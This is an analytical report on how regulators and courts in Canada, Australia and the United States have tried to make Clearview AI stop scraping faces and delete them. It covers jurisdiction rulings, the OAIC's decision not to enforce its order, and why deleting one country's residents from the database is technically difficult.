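Even those pictures would not be safe to use, because the act allows collection only for purposes that a reasonable person would find appropriate. The act's wording makes this a separate limit, although the judgment in places describes it as another way for Clearview to avoid asking for consent. Clearview said the commissioner had treated every commercial purpose as unreasonable, but the court found no such reasoning in his decision. It also agreed with him that Clearview's purpose was to make money, not to enforce the law, even though it sells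 to the police. It noted that Clearview had distanced itself from policing when it denied responsibility for what happened to people its customers prosecuted.

Clearview added that people in British Columbia probably made up a "miniscule proportion" of its database. It gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to see how it could have, since it also said that it cannot tell which faces come from the province.

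### What the court meant by "enforceable"

Clearview's last argument was that the order was too broad, unenforceable, and unnecessary because the company had already stopped doing business in the province. The court replied that the withdrawal was temporary and seemed to be a response to the investigation. It quoted the Alberta judge's remark that a company should not be able to "escape the consequences of that investigation by leaving the jurisdiction".

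Clearview argued that the order was unenforceable because the words "best efforts" were too vague. It objected that the commissioner had not told it that the steps it took in Illinois would be enough, and that he had referred to "individuals" in the province, which might include visitors, rather than residents. The court answered that privacy regulators routinely use the phrase "best efforts" and that the Supreme Court has approved it even for constitutional remedies. It saw the order as a way to make Clearview meet with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could do.

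The court used "enforceable" to mean that the order was clear enough to be valid. It did not decide whether anyone could make a company in New York obey it. The flexible wording that saved the order may also make a breach harder to prove. If Clearview says that it has tried and found deletion impossible, the commissioner has to show that it could have done more, but only Clearview can see inside its database. A daily penalty like the French one would at least have required the company to prove that it had complied.

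### Alberta: a win for free expression, but not for Clearview

Justice Colin Feasby of Alberta's Court of King's Bench ruled on the province's order in May 2025. He agreed that Alberta's privacy act applied to Clearview and found the commissioner's narrow reading of "publicly available" reasonable, as Mondaq's *Clearview AI v. Alberta* explains. Alberta's exception for publicly available information, like British Columbia's, covers publications and gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples.

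But in Alberta, Clearview also challenged the consent rule itself under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects freedom of expression. A court first asks whether a law limits expression and, if so, whether the government can justify the limit. Feasby held that gathering and organising information from the web for customers is a form of expression, even when software does the work. The consent rule limited that expression because nobody can ask billions of people for permission.

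Feasby thought that protecting privacy justified some limit, but that this one covered far too much. On the commissioner's reading, the rule would also require an ordinary search engine to get consent before indexing a web page with somebody's name or picture on it. He struck the examples from the regulation, which left the word "publication" with its ordinary meaning, including what people deliberately post online for anyone to see.

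Feasby's reasoning has merit. European regulators distinguish Clearview from Google because Clearview turns faces into biometric data, but Alberta's consent rule applied to names as much as to face vectors, and Feasby objected to that breadth. Alberta could probably answer the objection with a rule that covers only biometric data, which would exempt search engines but still require Clearview to get consent.

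The order stood despite Clearview's victory, because Feasby also upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose. A company needs such a purpose even for information that it may use without consent. By April 2026, Alberta's Court of Appeal had not published a decision in the case.

As a result, a snapshot on an open Facebook profile now counts as publicly available in Alberta but not in British Columbia. The British Columbia court cited Feasby's judgment on two other points and did not discuss his ruling on the Charter. Clearview had used the Charter there only to interpret the exception, and the court held that judges may do so only if a law is ambiguous, which this one was not. That ruling does not prevent anyone from challenging British Columbia's regulation directly, as Clearview did in Alberta.

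### Québec: a ruling on secrecy

The Québec case has moved more slowly. In March 2025, in the ruling that lawyers usually cite, the Court of Québec granted part of Clearview's request to keep material in the case confidential and under seal. It did not decide whether the province's order was valid. The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*, an article of April 2026, found no decision on the order itself, and none has come to light since, five years after the regulator made the order.

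### The application to the Supreme Court

Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April 2026 for permission to appeal in the British Columbia case. The court's docket, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), shows that the province's commissioner and attorney general filed their answers in May and Clearview replied on 1 June. By early December there was no public sign that the court had decided whether to take the case.

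The Supreme Court accepts only a small share of requests to appeal, mainly those that raise a question of national importance. Clearview can reasonably argue that its case does, because the two provinces now treat the same public profile differently and no earlier Supreme Court case deals with a company whose only continuing link to a province is its web crawler.

The Supreme Court may also want to decide a related case first. The federal privacy commissioner accuses Facebook of sharing users' information with outside apps without proper consent. In 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal held in that case that the federal privacy law weighs a company's need against a person's right, and the British Columbia judges relied on this when they rejected Clearview's theory of two equal rights. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal on 19 March 2026 and had not ruled by early July, according to its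 docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. A win for Facebook on that point would remove one basis for the Clearview judgment, but would not affect the British Columbia court's reading of "publication" or its finding of a real and substantial connection.

If the Supreme Court refuses to hear Clearview's appeal, the British Columbia order becomes final. Section 57 of the province's act would then let people sue the company for actual harm. American courts are more willing to enforce compensation awards than fines, but each person would have to prove harm, and most people in the database don't know they are in it.

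### Photographers try copyright

Canadians who own the copyright in photographs in Clearview's database could also get compensation through a proposed class action. The photographer Ha Vi Doan sued on their behalf in the Federal Court, alleging that Clearview copied the photographs without permission. In 2023 the court refused to let the case go ahead as a class action, largely because it saw no workable way to identify the class members. The Federal Court of Appeal revived the proposal in 2025. No court has yet decided whether Clearview infringed anyone's copyright.

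The case would not help everyone the privacy commissioners tried to protect. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it, so someone who appears in a friend's holiday picture has a privacy complaint but no copyright claim.

However, the damages could be very large. In Canada, a copyright owner can choose fixed damages of C$500 to C$20,000 for each work that a business infringes, without proving any loss. A million photographs at the lowest rate would come to C$500 million, several times the European fines combined. Judges can award less when the total would be grossly out of proportion, and they probably would here.

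Clearview's arguments about location may also work better in Doan's case than they did against the privacy order. The British Columbia court thought *SOCAN* was out of date for privacy, but *SOCAN* was a copyright case, and Clearview can say that it made its copies in Virginia. If Doan won, though, Clearview would have trouble describing a judgment in favour of private people as a foreign penalty. It could also find it harder to argue in New York that the Canadian court had no power over it, because it has defended the case in Canada.

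### What Clearview has obeyed

Clearview has stayed out of Canada since July 2020, as the commissioners recommended and the British Columbia order requires. The investigation prompted it to leave, seven months before the joint report and seventeen months before the orders. The orders may have helped to keep it away. Clearview has told the courts that it wants to be free to leave a market when the rules change, and the judges in British Columbia suspected that it also wanted the option of coming back.

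There is no sign that Clearview has stopped collecting images of Canadians' faces or deleted those it has. Iyer wrote in February 2026 that the company had kept collecting facial data from people in British Columbia after it left the market. Clearview argued in court that its crawler cannot avoid the province, which suggests it has not stopped.

Clearview may have had no duty to obey for part of this time, because British Columbia's act does not require a company to comply with an order while a judicial review it filed by the deadline is pending. It has had less of an excuse since December 2024, when the judge dismissed its challenge. But nobody is known to have prosecuted Clearview for disobeying, and the commissioner has not announced any agreement with the company on what its best efforts should be.

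## What happened after Australia's order became final?

In October 2021 Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), ordered Clearview to stop collecting facial data on people in Australia and to destroy what it had. Clearview appealed, lost the main argument and dropped the appeal in August 2023, which left the order in force. A year later the OAIC announced that it would take no further action to enforce the order, although it had not established whether Clearview had complied.

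### Five breaches and ninety days

The OAIC and Britain's ICO opened a joint investigation in July 2020. They gathered evidence together but decided separately how to act on it (OAIC, 2021). Angelene Falk, then Australia's Information Commissioner, signed her ruling on 14 October 2021 and published it on 3 November, six months before the ICO issued its fine.

Falk found that Clearview had broken the Privacy Act in five ways, according to the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy* (2021):

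- It collected sensitive information without consent.
- It collected personal information by unfair means.
- It did not take reasonable steps to tell people about the collection.
- It did not take reasonable steps to make sure that the information it disclosed was accurate.
- It did not take reasonable steps to set up procedures for following the law.

The order covered photographs and face vectors. Sadler reported in *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians* that Clearview had 90 days to destroy what it held. That deadline fell in January 2022, counting from the date of the ruling.

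Clearview had argued that its data was not personal information, that the act did not apply to an American company, and that it had stopped serving Australian police soon after the investigation began. Falk rejected the first two arguments, and the third did not help Clearview because she objected to its collection of data as well as its sales. She also pointed to the company's patent application, which mentions uses in dating, retail and the payment of social benefits. That made it harder for Clearview to defend the system purely as a tool for fighting crime.

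Falk did not impose a fine because she had no power to. An Australian commissioner has to apply to a federal court for a penalty, as the OAIC explains in its guidance, and Falk did not apply for one.

### When does a web crawler carry on business?

Clearview appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on the day the OAIC published the ruling. The tribunal could reconsider the whole decision and substitute its own, whereas the British Columbia courts mostly considered whether the commissioner's decision had been reasonable.

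The Privacy Act applies to a foreign company only if the company has an "Australian link". When Falk made her order, a company had that link if it carried on business in Australia and had collected or held the information there. The act does not define carrying on business. Bright Law's *When is a foreign company subject to Australian privacy law?* notes that Clearview had no office in Australia and had earned no revenue there. Clearview had also closed its Australian trial accounts by March 2020, according to iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds*.

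Damien O'Donovan, the senior member who decided the case, ruled on 8 May 2023 that Clearview was "carrying on business in Australia" anyway, and would be for as long as its crawler kept taking information from servers there, the Shepparton News reported. Falk had reasoned similarly, calling the repeated, automated collection "fundamental to their commercial enterprise". Collecting from a web address ending in .au did not count if the server was abroad.

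This rule is clear but has odd results. An Australian's holiday pictures on an American social network may be stored on a server in Oregon, while a Sydney newspaper's picture of a visiting Dane may be stored on one in Sydney. Only collecting the Dane's picture would help show that Clearview does business in Australia. A company could therefore try to avoid the act by setting its crawler to skip servers in Australia, and still collect millions of Australian faces from servers elsewhere. British Columbia's test is harder to avoid this way.

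Clearview may have tried this. The security news site CyberMaterial reports that the company had blocked its crawler from Australian servers but let the block lapse in January 2023, four months before the ruling. If that is right, Clearview lost the argument partly through carelessness, but CyberMaterial is a weak source for such an important detail.

Smith, Bloch and colleagues called the decision a landmark in *Ever expanding jurisdiction* (2023). The law firm Lander & Rogers pointed out that judges had rarely considered how far the act reaches abroad. But a tribunal's ruling does not bind a court, so Clearview could have argued the point again if the OAIC had ever sued.

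O'Donovan agreed with the OAIC that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and lacked proper procedures, but he did not consider the scraping unfair, according to Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act*. He left it to a further hearing to decide what Clearview must do about the breaches.

### A withdrawal that cost Clearview little

Clearview withdrew its appeal on 8 August 2023, before that hearing could take place. The tribunal had not yet replaced Falk's order, so the order remained in force, including her finding of unfair collection, which O'Donovan had not supported.

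By withdrawing, Clearview gave up the chance of a narrower order and accepted the one it had fought for 21 months. This decision makes more sense if the company did not expect anyone to enforce either order. It saved Clearview the cost of another hearing and avoided a new order that might have specified exactly what the company had to do.

The OAIC then had a final order with no appeal pending, which the ICO has never had, but it still did not know whether Clearview had complied. In May 2024, Greens Senator David Shoebridge asked Carly Kind, by then Privacy Commissioner, whether the company had deleted the Australian images, or at least said that it had. Kind answered that her office was looking into it and that the question was hard because Clearview was not in Australia.

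### What a court case would have required

Internal papers that the OAIC released under freedom of information law show what it was considering that summer. To enforce the order, it would have had to apply to a federal court under section 55A of the Privacy Act. The court would have considered afresh whether Clearview had interfered with anyone's privacy, so the OAIC could not have relied on its order alone.

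The OAIC's lawyers estimated that the case would cost A$550,000 if Clearview fought it and A$210,000 if Clearview didn't take part. They thought they could have a statement of claim ready within three weeks and an application to serve it abroad two weeks after that. If Clearview took part, a judgment might take another one to two years.

The estimate for service abroad may have been optimistic. The lawyers noted that the same step had been contentious in the OAIC's case against Facebook, and understood that it had taken about two months. But Facebook then challenged service all the way to the High Court, and the dispute did not end until March 2023, three years after the OAIC sued.

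The OAIC also needed evidence that Clearview was disobeying the order. The regulator had already paid the security firm CyberCX A$20,000 for a report. A draft public statement from August 2024 said that Kind had no evidence of a breach, and that the limits of current technology made it hard to tell whether Clearview was still operating in Australia. Under the server test, the OAIC would also have to show that the crawler still visited computers in Australia, and their owners may not be able to recognise it.

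The OAIC may have had an easier way to prove a breach, though a smaller one than refusing to delete faces. In its written answer to Shoebridge, it said that Clearview was "required to provide confirmation of its compliance", but did not say that Clearview had provided any. If Clearview had provided none, the OAIC could have proved that from its own files, without examining the database or the crawler.

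A recent court defeat for another Australian regulator also seems to have discouraged the OAIC. The OAIC papers include the Federal Court's May 2024 judgment in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*. The commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, wanted the social network X to hide from all users, worldwide, a video of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church. X had blocked the 65 posts containing the video for users with Australian internet addresses. Justice Kennett wrote that courts "rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced," and he refused to extend a temporary injunction partly because both sides' experts agreed that no American court would enforce it.

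The OAIC had a stronger case than the one against X. Kennett's main objection there was that Australia would be deciding what people in every other country could watch, whereas Falk's order protects only people in Australia. Kennett was also ruling on a temporary measure, and he accepted that an order's power to educate or deter can matter more when the order is final. He added that the enforcement problem was no reason to excuse X entirely.

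### The reasons Kind gave, and the ones she left out

By 1 July 2024, OAIC staff were writing about "the decision not to progress enforcement in the courts". Two days later, officials finalised the answer to Shoebridge, which said only that the commissioner would be "considering next steps". The public learned of the decision on 21 August from the OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024).

Kind said she had considered whether her office should "invest further resources" in a company it had already investigated, and that Clearview had faced regulators in at least three other jurisdictions and a class action in the United States. She was "not satisfied that further action is warranted" "at this time", but said the order "still stands". She called Clearview's practices at the time of the order "troubling" and promised guidance for developers of generative AI, who were increasingly doing similar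 things.

The action abroad is a weak reason for stopping, because no foreign regulator could make the company delete an Australian's face.

Earlier drafts were more candid. One mentioned the difficulty of using the commissioner's powers across borders, the courts' reluctance to grant injunctions that other countries would not enforce, and the possible need for new laws. Falk, who was still at the OAIC, advised keeping the statement simple, and none of this appeared in the final version. In another email, a staff lawyer explained that discussing what the office had learned would "only highlight our limitations in preventing scraping under the Privacy Act". The lawyers also avoided telling organisations not to use Clearview, because that might suggest that the OAIC was doing nothing about a company it thought was still breaking the law.

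The statement played down press reports from early 2024 that Clearview was still collecting Australian faces. Kind's office said the reports contained nothing new and relied on what the company had told the tribunal in 2023. But InnovationAus' *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach* traces the renewed doubts to a 2024 interview with the news service MLex, in which Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said it was impossible to tell whether an Australian citizen or resident was in any of the company's images. If so, Clearview could hardly have identified and deleted the images of Australians. Even the 2023 statements were made more than a year after the original deadline, so they were relevant to whether Clearview had obeyed the order.

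Shoebridge told The Guardian (2024) that the suspicion of continued scraping "absolutely warrants further investigation". An introduction above legal scholar Rita Matulionyte's article, *Australia's privacy regulator drops face recognition case against predatory Clearview AI* (2024), called the decision a "significant victory" for the company and a loss of privacy for everyone else.

The OAIC's choice is easier to defend on financial grounds. Its lawyers saw little practical benefit in suing, its budget was shrinking, and it might have spent half a million dollars on a judgment that Clearview ignored. It was also looking into facial recognition elsewhere, including at the convenience store chain 7-Eleven, according to Biometric Update's *Aussie privacy watchdog casts evil eye at Clearview, Auror for biometrics collection*. A company with shops in Australia has something to lose if it ignores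 the regulator. But this argument applies only to litigation. The OAIC could have publicly asked Clearview for the confirmation Clearview owed, and published the reply or the lack of one, at very little expense.

### A longer reach and larger penalties

In December 2022, while Clearview's appeal was pending, Parliament removed the Privacy Act's requirement that a foreign company have collected or held the information in Australia. KWM's *Privacy in Law Annual Update 2023* (2023) explains that carrying on business in Australia is now enough for the Act to apply. In a new case against Clearview, the OAIC would still have to show that the crawler visits Australian servers, but not that any particular facial image came from one.

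Some lawyers think the change went too far. Pace, Kneller and colleagues, of the law firm Gadens, reported concerns that the act should still require some connection with Australia. Read literally, the act could now cover how an American company handles Americans' data in America, just because the company also does business in Australia. The old condition at least offered a way to limit the law to Australian material when a crawler visits servers everywhere.

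Maximum penalties also rose in 2022, as Jacobson, Zhang and Liu note in *A clear link*. Courts could previously fine a company up to A$2.22 million for a serious or repeated breach. The limit is now the greater of A$50 million and three times what the company gained from the breach. If the court cannot work out the gain, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach replaces that multiple. The higher limits apply only to later conduct, so the OAIC would need evidence of scraping after the change, and it would still face the American rule against collecting foreign penalties.

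Another reform, in force since June 2025, lets people in Australia sue for damages over serious invasions of privacy. It may be more useful against a company with no Australian assets, because American courts are more likely to enforce damages awarded to individuals than a fine. A claimant would have to show that Clearview acted intentionally or recklessly and that the invasion was serious, and could not rely on scraping that happened before the reform took effect.

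## Can Clearview delete the faces of one country's residents?

Nearly all the regulators in Europe, Britain, Canada and Australia have ordered Clearview to delete the faces of people in their territory. The company denies that their laws apply and says it cannot tell which faces those are. The second claim is largely true if an order covers every face, but Clearview stores enough information to find some of them, and in 2020 it used that information to block pictures linked to one American state.

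### What counts as a Canadian face?

In May 2021 Clearview told the Canadian privacy commissioners that deleting Canadians' faces was "impossible to execute". Its letter, quoted in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Order P2021-12* (2021), said nobody could tell "merely from photographs" whether the people in them were in Canada at the time, or were Canadian citizens or residents.

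People aren't always photographed in the country where they live. A photo taken in Vancouver may show a Spanish tourist, and a Vancouver student may be photographed in Madrid with nothing in the picture to show that she lives in Canada. The regulators' orders cause part of the difficulty because they don't all define the group to be protected in the same way. Britain's ICO wanted Clearview to delete the data of UK residents, while British Columbia's commissioner wrote of "individuals in" the province. The GDPR protects people who are in the Union, whatever their nationality.

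Clearview also saves the web address and text that came with each photograph, which it could use to help identify a country's residents. It told the Canadian investigators that it kept no information about names, nationality or location, according to the joint report attached to the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Order P21-08*. But in May 2020 it told a court in Illinois that it had blocked every photograph "geolocated in Illinois", so it may have meant that it keeps no separate record of these details.

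### Clues to where a person lives

Many phones and cameras save a photograph's coordinates in the image file. If the coordinates survive, software can quickly check exactly where the picture was taken. But Clearview estimates that only 2% of its images still have location data. A filter that used this data would also delete pictures of tourists and keep those of residents on holiday abroad.

The web address of the source page is more useful because Clearview stores it. A search for addresses ending in .uk would find pictures from British schools, sports clubs, employers and local newspapers. It would miss Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, all of which Clearview has scraped, because their addresses end in .com wherever the user lives. It would also catch many foreigners, since British newspaper websites carry pictures of people such as American politicians and Brazilian footballers. Searching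 addresses for place names, as Clearview did for Illinois with the word "Chicago", finds more pages but also produces false matches, such as pages about the musical Chicago or, in a search for "London", pages about the city in Ontario.

Clearview can also look up where the server that supplied a picture seems to be. This works for a small website on a local server. Large sites keep copies of their pictures in many places and usually send each visitor the nearest one, so a crawler running in Virginia may get a French person's picture from an American server. Server locations are also more useful for avoiding new pictures than for deleting old ones, because a website may have moved since Clearview copied it.

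The text around a photograph sometimes shows where the person lives, for instance when a profile includes "teacher in Leeds". Software can now read such text cheaply, but many profiles give no location, and others are out of date or refer to where somebody grew up. The language of the page is another clue, but English is a poor guide to whether a person lives in Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States.

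Clearview could go further and investigate each person. Its prototype assistant, InquiryIQ, is supposed to find a matched person's addresses and employers on the web, which makes it harder to believe that the company cannot find out where anyone lives. But using such a tool on everyone in the database would be a far greater intrusion than the one regulators want to end.

### Why opting out requires a face

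A person who asks Clearview to remove their pictures can say where they live, but the company still has to find the pictures. A name is not enough because many pages don't give one. The person therefore has to submit a photograph, and Clearview runs the same search on it as it would for the police.

This finds pictures that the location clues miss, including those that friends have posted without a name. It can miss pictures that are blurred, taken from the side or many years old. It can also match strangers, because the database is so large. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers only once in a billion comparisons. Comparing one submitted face with 50 billion stored ones would still produce about 50 false matches:

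50,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 50

At one mistake in a million comparisons, there would be 50,000 mistakes. The Canadian joint report cites 2019 research by the US standards agency NIST, which found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black people than for white people. If that gap applied here, one request could remove 500 to 5,000 strangers' pictures instead of 50.

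A false match does less harm in a deletion than in a police search, where it can put an innocent person under suspicion. A mistaken deletion removes a stranger's picture, which the stranger may well welcome, though Clearview's customers might lose a lead. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for a looser standard for matching faces than the police would want.

Clearview would also have to check the identity of anyone who asks for deletion. Otherwise, people could remove somebody else by sending in that person's photograph. But checking means collecting more personal data. PimEyes, another face search engine, asks for a photograph and an identity document. The Cook County State's Attorney's Office (2024), the prosecutor for the Chicago area, advised residents to hide their names on the document because it could confirm their identity to a foreign company.

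### How a deleted face comes back

Deleting a face does not stop the crawler from finding it again. The original picture may still be online, or a friend may post a new one. If Clearview has erased all its data on the person, it can't recognise the new picture as one it should leave out.

Clearview could keep a list of the web addresses of deleted pictures, or a digital fingerprint of each file. That would stop it from copying the same file from the same page again, but it could still collect a resized copy, which has a different fingerprint, or a new photograph at a new address. To recognise the person, it would need to keep their face vector on a block list and compare every new face with it.

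So to honour a deletion request, Clearview would have to keep the most sensitive part of the data, the face vector. A person can agree to that when they opt out, and the company could promise to use the vector for nothing else. But to check a new picture against the block list, Clearview would have to compute a vector for each person in the picture. Most of those people would not have consented, so a block list would not satisfy a regulator who objects to computing vectors without consent.

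A block list doesn't work for an entire country. To exclude everyone in Britain, Clearview would need a photograph of each of them, and the government would have to send it something like the passport database. No privacy regulator would propose that. An opt-out therefore helps only people who know about Clearview and trust it with a photograph.

The Illinois opt-out is weaker still, because a face blocked from search results can still be in the database. Clearview agreed to the opt-out when it settled a lawsuit in 2022. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*, residents upload a photograph and fill out a form to have their faceprints blocked from search results, including those shown to the police. Techdirt, a technology blog, described the form as a way to avoid being caught in future scraping. The ACLU's description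 is probably more accurate, because the ACLU brought the case and Clearview's own privacy policy also offers Illinois residents a way to "opt-out of appearing in Clearview search" results.

Clearview fairly objects that the people with the most reason to opt out are those who expect the police to look for them. That is an argument about what the law should allow, and it doesn't show that Clearview is unable to remove people who apply.

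### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are assumptions, apart from the 2% for location data. Suppose the database holds 50 billion images, roughly its advertised size in mid-2024, and 1% of them, or 500 million, show residents of one country. That share is perhaps a reasonable guess for Britain, which has a little under 1% of the world's population. Suppose also that Clearview applies each method to the pictures the previous ones missed. For simplicity, assume that every picture with location data was taken in the person's home country.

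| Method | Assumed share of remaining pictures it catches | Residents' pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 500 million |
| Location data in the file | 2% | 490 million |
| Country of the website | 15% | 417 million |
| Server address | 5% | 396 million |
| Text around the photograph | 10% | 356 million |
| Opt-outs by 1% of residents, each finding 90% of the person's pictures | 0.9% | 353 million |

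About 71% of the pictures would remain. Under more generous assumptions, where the website's country identified 30% of the pictures, the server address 10% and the text 40%, about 184 million would still remain.

The filters would also delete pictures of people from elsewhere. If they wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the other 49.5 billion images, Clearview would lose about 248 million of them, more than the 147 million residents' pictures removed in the table. Rough filters would therefore do a poor job of removing a country's residents, though Clearview would lose less than 1% of its database in total by using them.

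Clearview could find many more residents' pictures by using its own search engine. Once a clue suggests that one picture shows a resident, Clearview could search for that face and delete the other pictures too. At the rates in the table, the four location clues together identify about 29% of residents' pictures. If someone has ten pictures and each has that chance independently, the chance that at least one is identified is 1 − 0.71¹⁰, or about 97%.

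The real figure would be lower, because the pictures aren't independent. A person whose ten photographs are all on Instagram may have no location data or local web address in any of them. One holiday photo taken in London could also lead the software to delete every picture of a Canadian by mistake, and a false match could make it delete a stranger's pictures too. The method also involves running a face search on millions of people who hadn't asked for one. A regulator might accept that as a last use of the data before Clearview destroys it, but neither the British Columbia order nor the Alberta one mentions the idea.

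### What Clearview did for Illinois

Illinois has a law that lets people sue companies for taking their biometric data without consent. Facing such a lawsuit in May 2020, Clearview described a set of measures to the court:

- It had blocked searches of all pictures in its database with location data from Illinois.
- It would compute no vectors for new images whose data linked them to the state.
- It would do the same for images on servers with Illinois internet addresses, and for websites with words such as "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their addresses.
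- It would refuse to run a search if a customer's own picture carried Illinois location data.
- It would let residents opt out.

So the company had used most of the clues above, apart from the text around a picture, but to block pictures rather than delete them. Its court filing said that it had blocked access to the Illinois data "until the conclusion of these litigations" and was keeping the data secure in the meantime. Companies normally have to preserve evidence during a lawsuit, and software that can find pictures to block can also find them to delete, so the blocking doesn't show that Clearview was unable to delete the data.

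Clearview described the results very differently to a court and to regulators. In October 2020 it told a state judge in Chicago that the changes had prevented it from collecting Illinois residents' biometric data and left nothing for the court to decide, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI seeks dismissal of biometric data privacy suit*. A year later it told the Canadian commissioners that the same kind of measures relied on "very rough proxies". The second account is much easier to believe, because somebody in Chicago with an ordinary Instagram account and no location data would have passed every filter.

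In September 2021, the Canadian commissioners wrote to Clearview to ask why it could not do for their provinces what it had done for Illinois. Justice Iyer later wrote that the company "did not say why", but it had given a partial answer in letters of 5 October. Clearview wrote that location data shows only where someone took a picture, not where the people in it live, and that removing all Canadians "simply cannot be done". That explains why the Illinois measures would not fully satisfy the commissioners, but Clearview seems never to have explained why it could not take them in British Columbia anyway.

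In November 2020, before the joint report came out, Clearview offered to try to limit the collection of images "that it is able to identify as Canadian" if the commissioners suspended their investigation. The commissioners refused. The offer is hard to reconcile with the claim that Clearview could do nothing.

### How regulators and judges answered

The two western commissioners drew different conclusions from the same correspondence. Michael McEvoy, British Columbia's commissioner, decided that Clearview could "severely limit if not eliminate" its use of British Columbians' data, and wrote that this was "not a question of cannot but rather will not". He was right that Clearview could limit its use of the data, but the Illinois measures gave him no good reason to think it could eliminate that use.

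Jill Clayton, in Alberta, accepted Clearview's description of its Illinois method as a "very imperfect proxy", but saw nothing to stop her from ordering a similar method. Under her order, Clearview could comply by taking "similar good faith steps" to those in Illinois, and had 50 days to report what it had done. McEvoy also wanted written evidence of compliance, by 25 January 2022.

Clayton's version is better because it requires something that Clearview can certainly do. It also leaves less room to argue about what the company must try, which was Clearview's complaint about the "best efforts" wording in British Columbia. But Clearview could obey the order completely and still hold most Albertans' faces.

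No court has overturned either order as impossible to carry out. The British Columbia judges upheld the "best efforts" wording and treated Clearview's inability to exclude the province as evidence of the company's connection to it. In Alberta, Justice Feasby found the order clear and enforceable. According to Canadian Lawyer's summary of the judgment, *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, he considered Clearview's difficulty "a problem of its own making". Alberta's Court of Appeal scheduled Clearview's appeal for 9 October 2026, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews*, and no decision has been found.

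The Alberta answer is fair to the regulators, since otherwise a company could escape a deletion order by choosing not to record where its data came from. But although deletion would now be simple if Clearview had recorded where everyone in its database lived, those records would have made the database even more intrusive in the meantime.

In October 2026, Clearview claimed in London that a deletion order could end its business, Burt reported. Losing only British faces could hardly do that, because they are probably a small part of the database and Clearview's main customers are American. The claim makes more sense if Clearview cannot sort British faces from the rest and would have to delete everything to comply fully. It might also fear that every other country would then demand deletion too.

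If so, the argument depends on how strictly a court reads the order. Clearview could run filters like the Illinois ones and stay in business, as it has in the United States since 2020. If the British case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, the judges could substitute a notice that requires those filters, as Clayton did.

### Who could check?

There is no public evidence that any regulator has inspected Clearview's servers. The Canadian investigators relied on public sources, Clearview's written answers, records of its activities, submissions from possible users and two meetings in June 2020. They did not test the software's accuracy. When the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, decided to take no further action, it did not report checking whether Clearview had deleted the data.

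A regulator could test the database from outside. It would need a group of residents who were known to have been in the database and agreed to submit their photographs, and a customer willing to run the searches, such as an American police force. If it picked 1,000 of the residents at random and later searches found none of them, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the group were still searchable. The test would work only if Clearview didn't know whose faces to expect. Even then, the regulator could not tell whether Clearview had deleted the faces or only blocked them, because a search returns nothing in either case.

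Only an inspector with access to Clearview's servers and backups could confirm that it had deleted the faces, and European officials can't go to Virginia and demand that access. Even an inspector would have the same problem as Clearview, because nobody can count the British faces left in 70 billion pictures without first working out which ones are British. Orders that specify a method are much easier to verify than orders that specify a group of people, since an inspector could easily check whether any picture from a .uk address remained, or whether the crawler still computed vectors for images with British location data.

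### The software trained on the faces

Clearview computes each 512-number vector with a neural network, a program trained on examples. Deleting the images and vectors would leave this network in place. The British Columbia and Alberta orders cover the images and vectors but not the network. If Clearview trained it on scraped faces, the company would still benefit from those faces after deleting them.

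Keeping the network would do little direct harm to the people in the pictures, because although it can turn any face into a vector, it can't find someone whose vectors have been deleted from the database. The argument for deleting it is that a company should not keep a product built with data it had no right to use.

The US Federal Trade Commission has acted on that principle. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The commission said Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face vectors of users who had not expressly consented, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. It also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2023 the commission required the pharmacy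 chain Rite Aid to delete photos from the facial recognition system in its shops, along with models developed from them.

Everalbum's task was easier than Clearview's would be, because its users had accounts and it knew who had uploaded each picture. It had also given users in Illinois and the EU a choice about facial recognition that most others did not get. Clearview has no such accounts for the people in its database. It also made them no promises, so a regulator could not simply repeat the deception case against Everalbum.

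An order to delete Clearview's network would be expensive to obey. Engineers can't reliably remove one country's faces from a trained network, so they would normally have to train a new one without them. The new network's face vectors would not be comparable with the old ones, so Clearview would also have to recompute the vectors for its whole collection. It would not need to know where anyone lived, though, if it trained the new network only on photographs whose subjects had agreed to that use.

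## What did American courts obtain that foreign regulators did not?

American lawsuits produced a binding order that Clearview agreed to and appears to obey, which no foreign regulator has achieved. Since May 2022, the order has barred the company from selling access to its face database to most private buyers in the United States. The lawsuits have not stopped the scraping, though, and the people in the photographs have received no money. A proposed class settlement, nominally worth about $52 million, lost its court approval in July 2026.

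### The Illinois biometric law

Most of Clearview's legal trouble in the United States comes from the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). The federal court for the Northern District of Illinois set out the law's main rules in its class action opinion, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. A private company needs a person's written consent to collect their biometric information. It may not sell or otherwise profit from that information, and may disclose it only in a few situations, such as with consent or under a warrant.

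Under BIPA, people can sue a company that has misused their data rather than rely on a regulator to act. They can recover $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or their actual losses if those are higher. They can also claim legal fees and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. The fixed sums matter because hardly anyone could put a figure on the harm from one scraped photograph.

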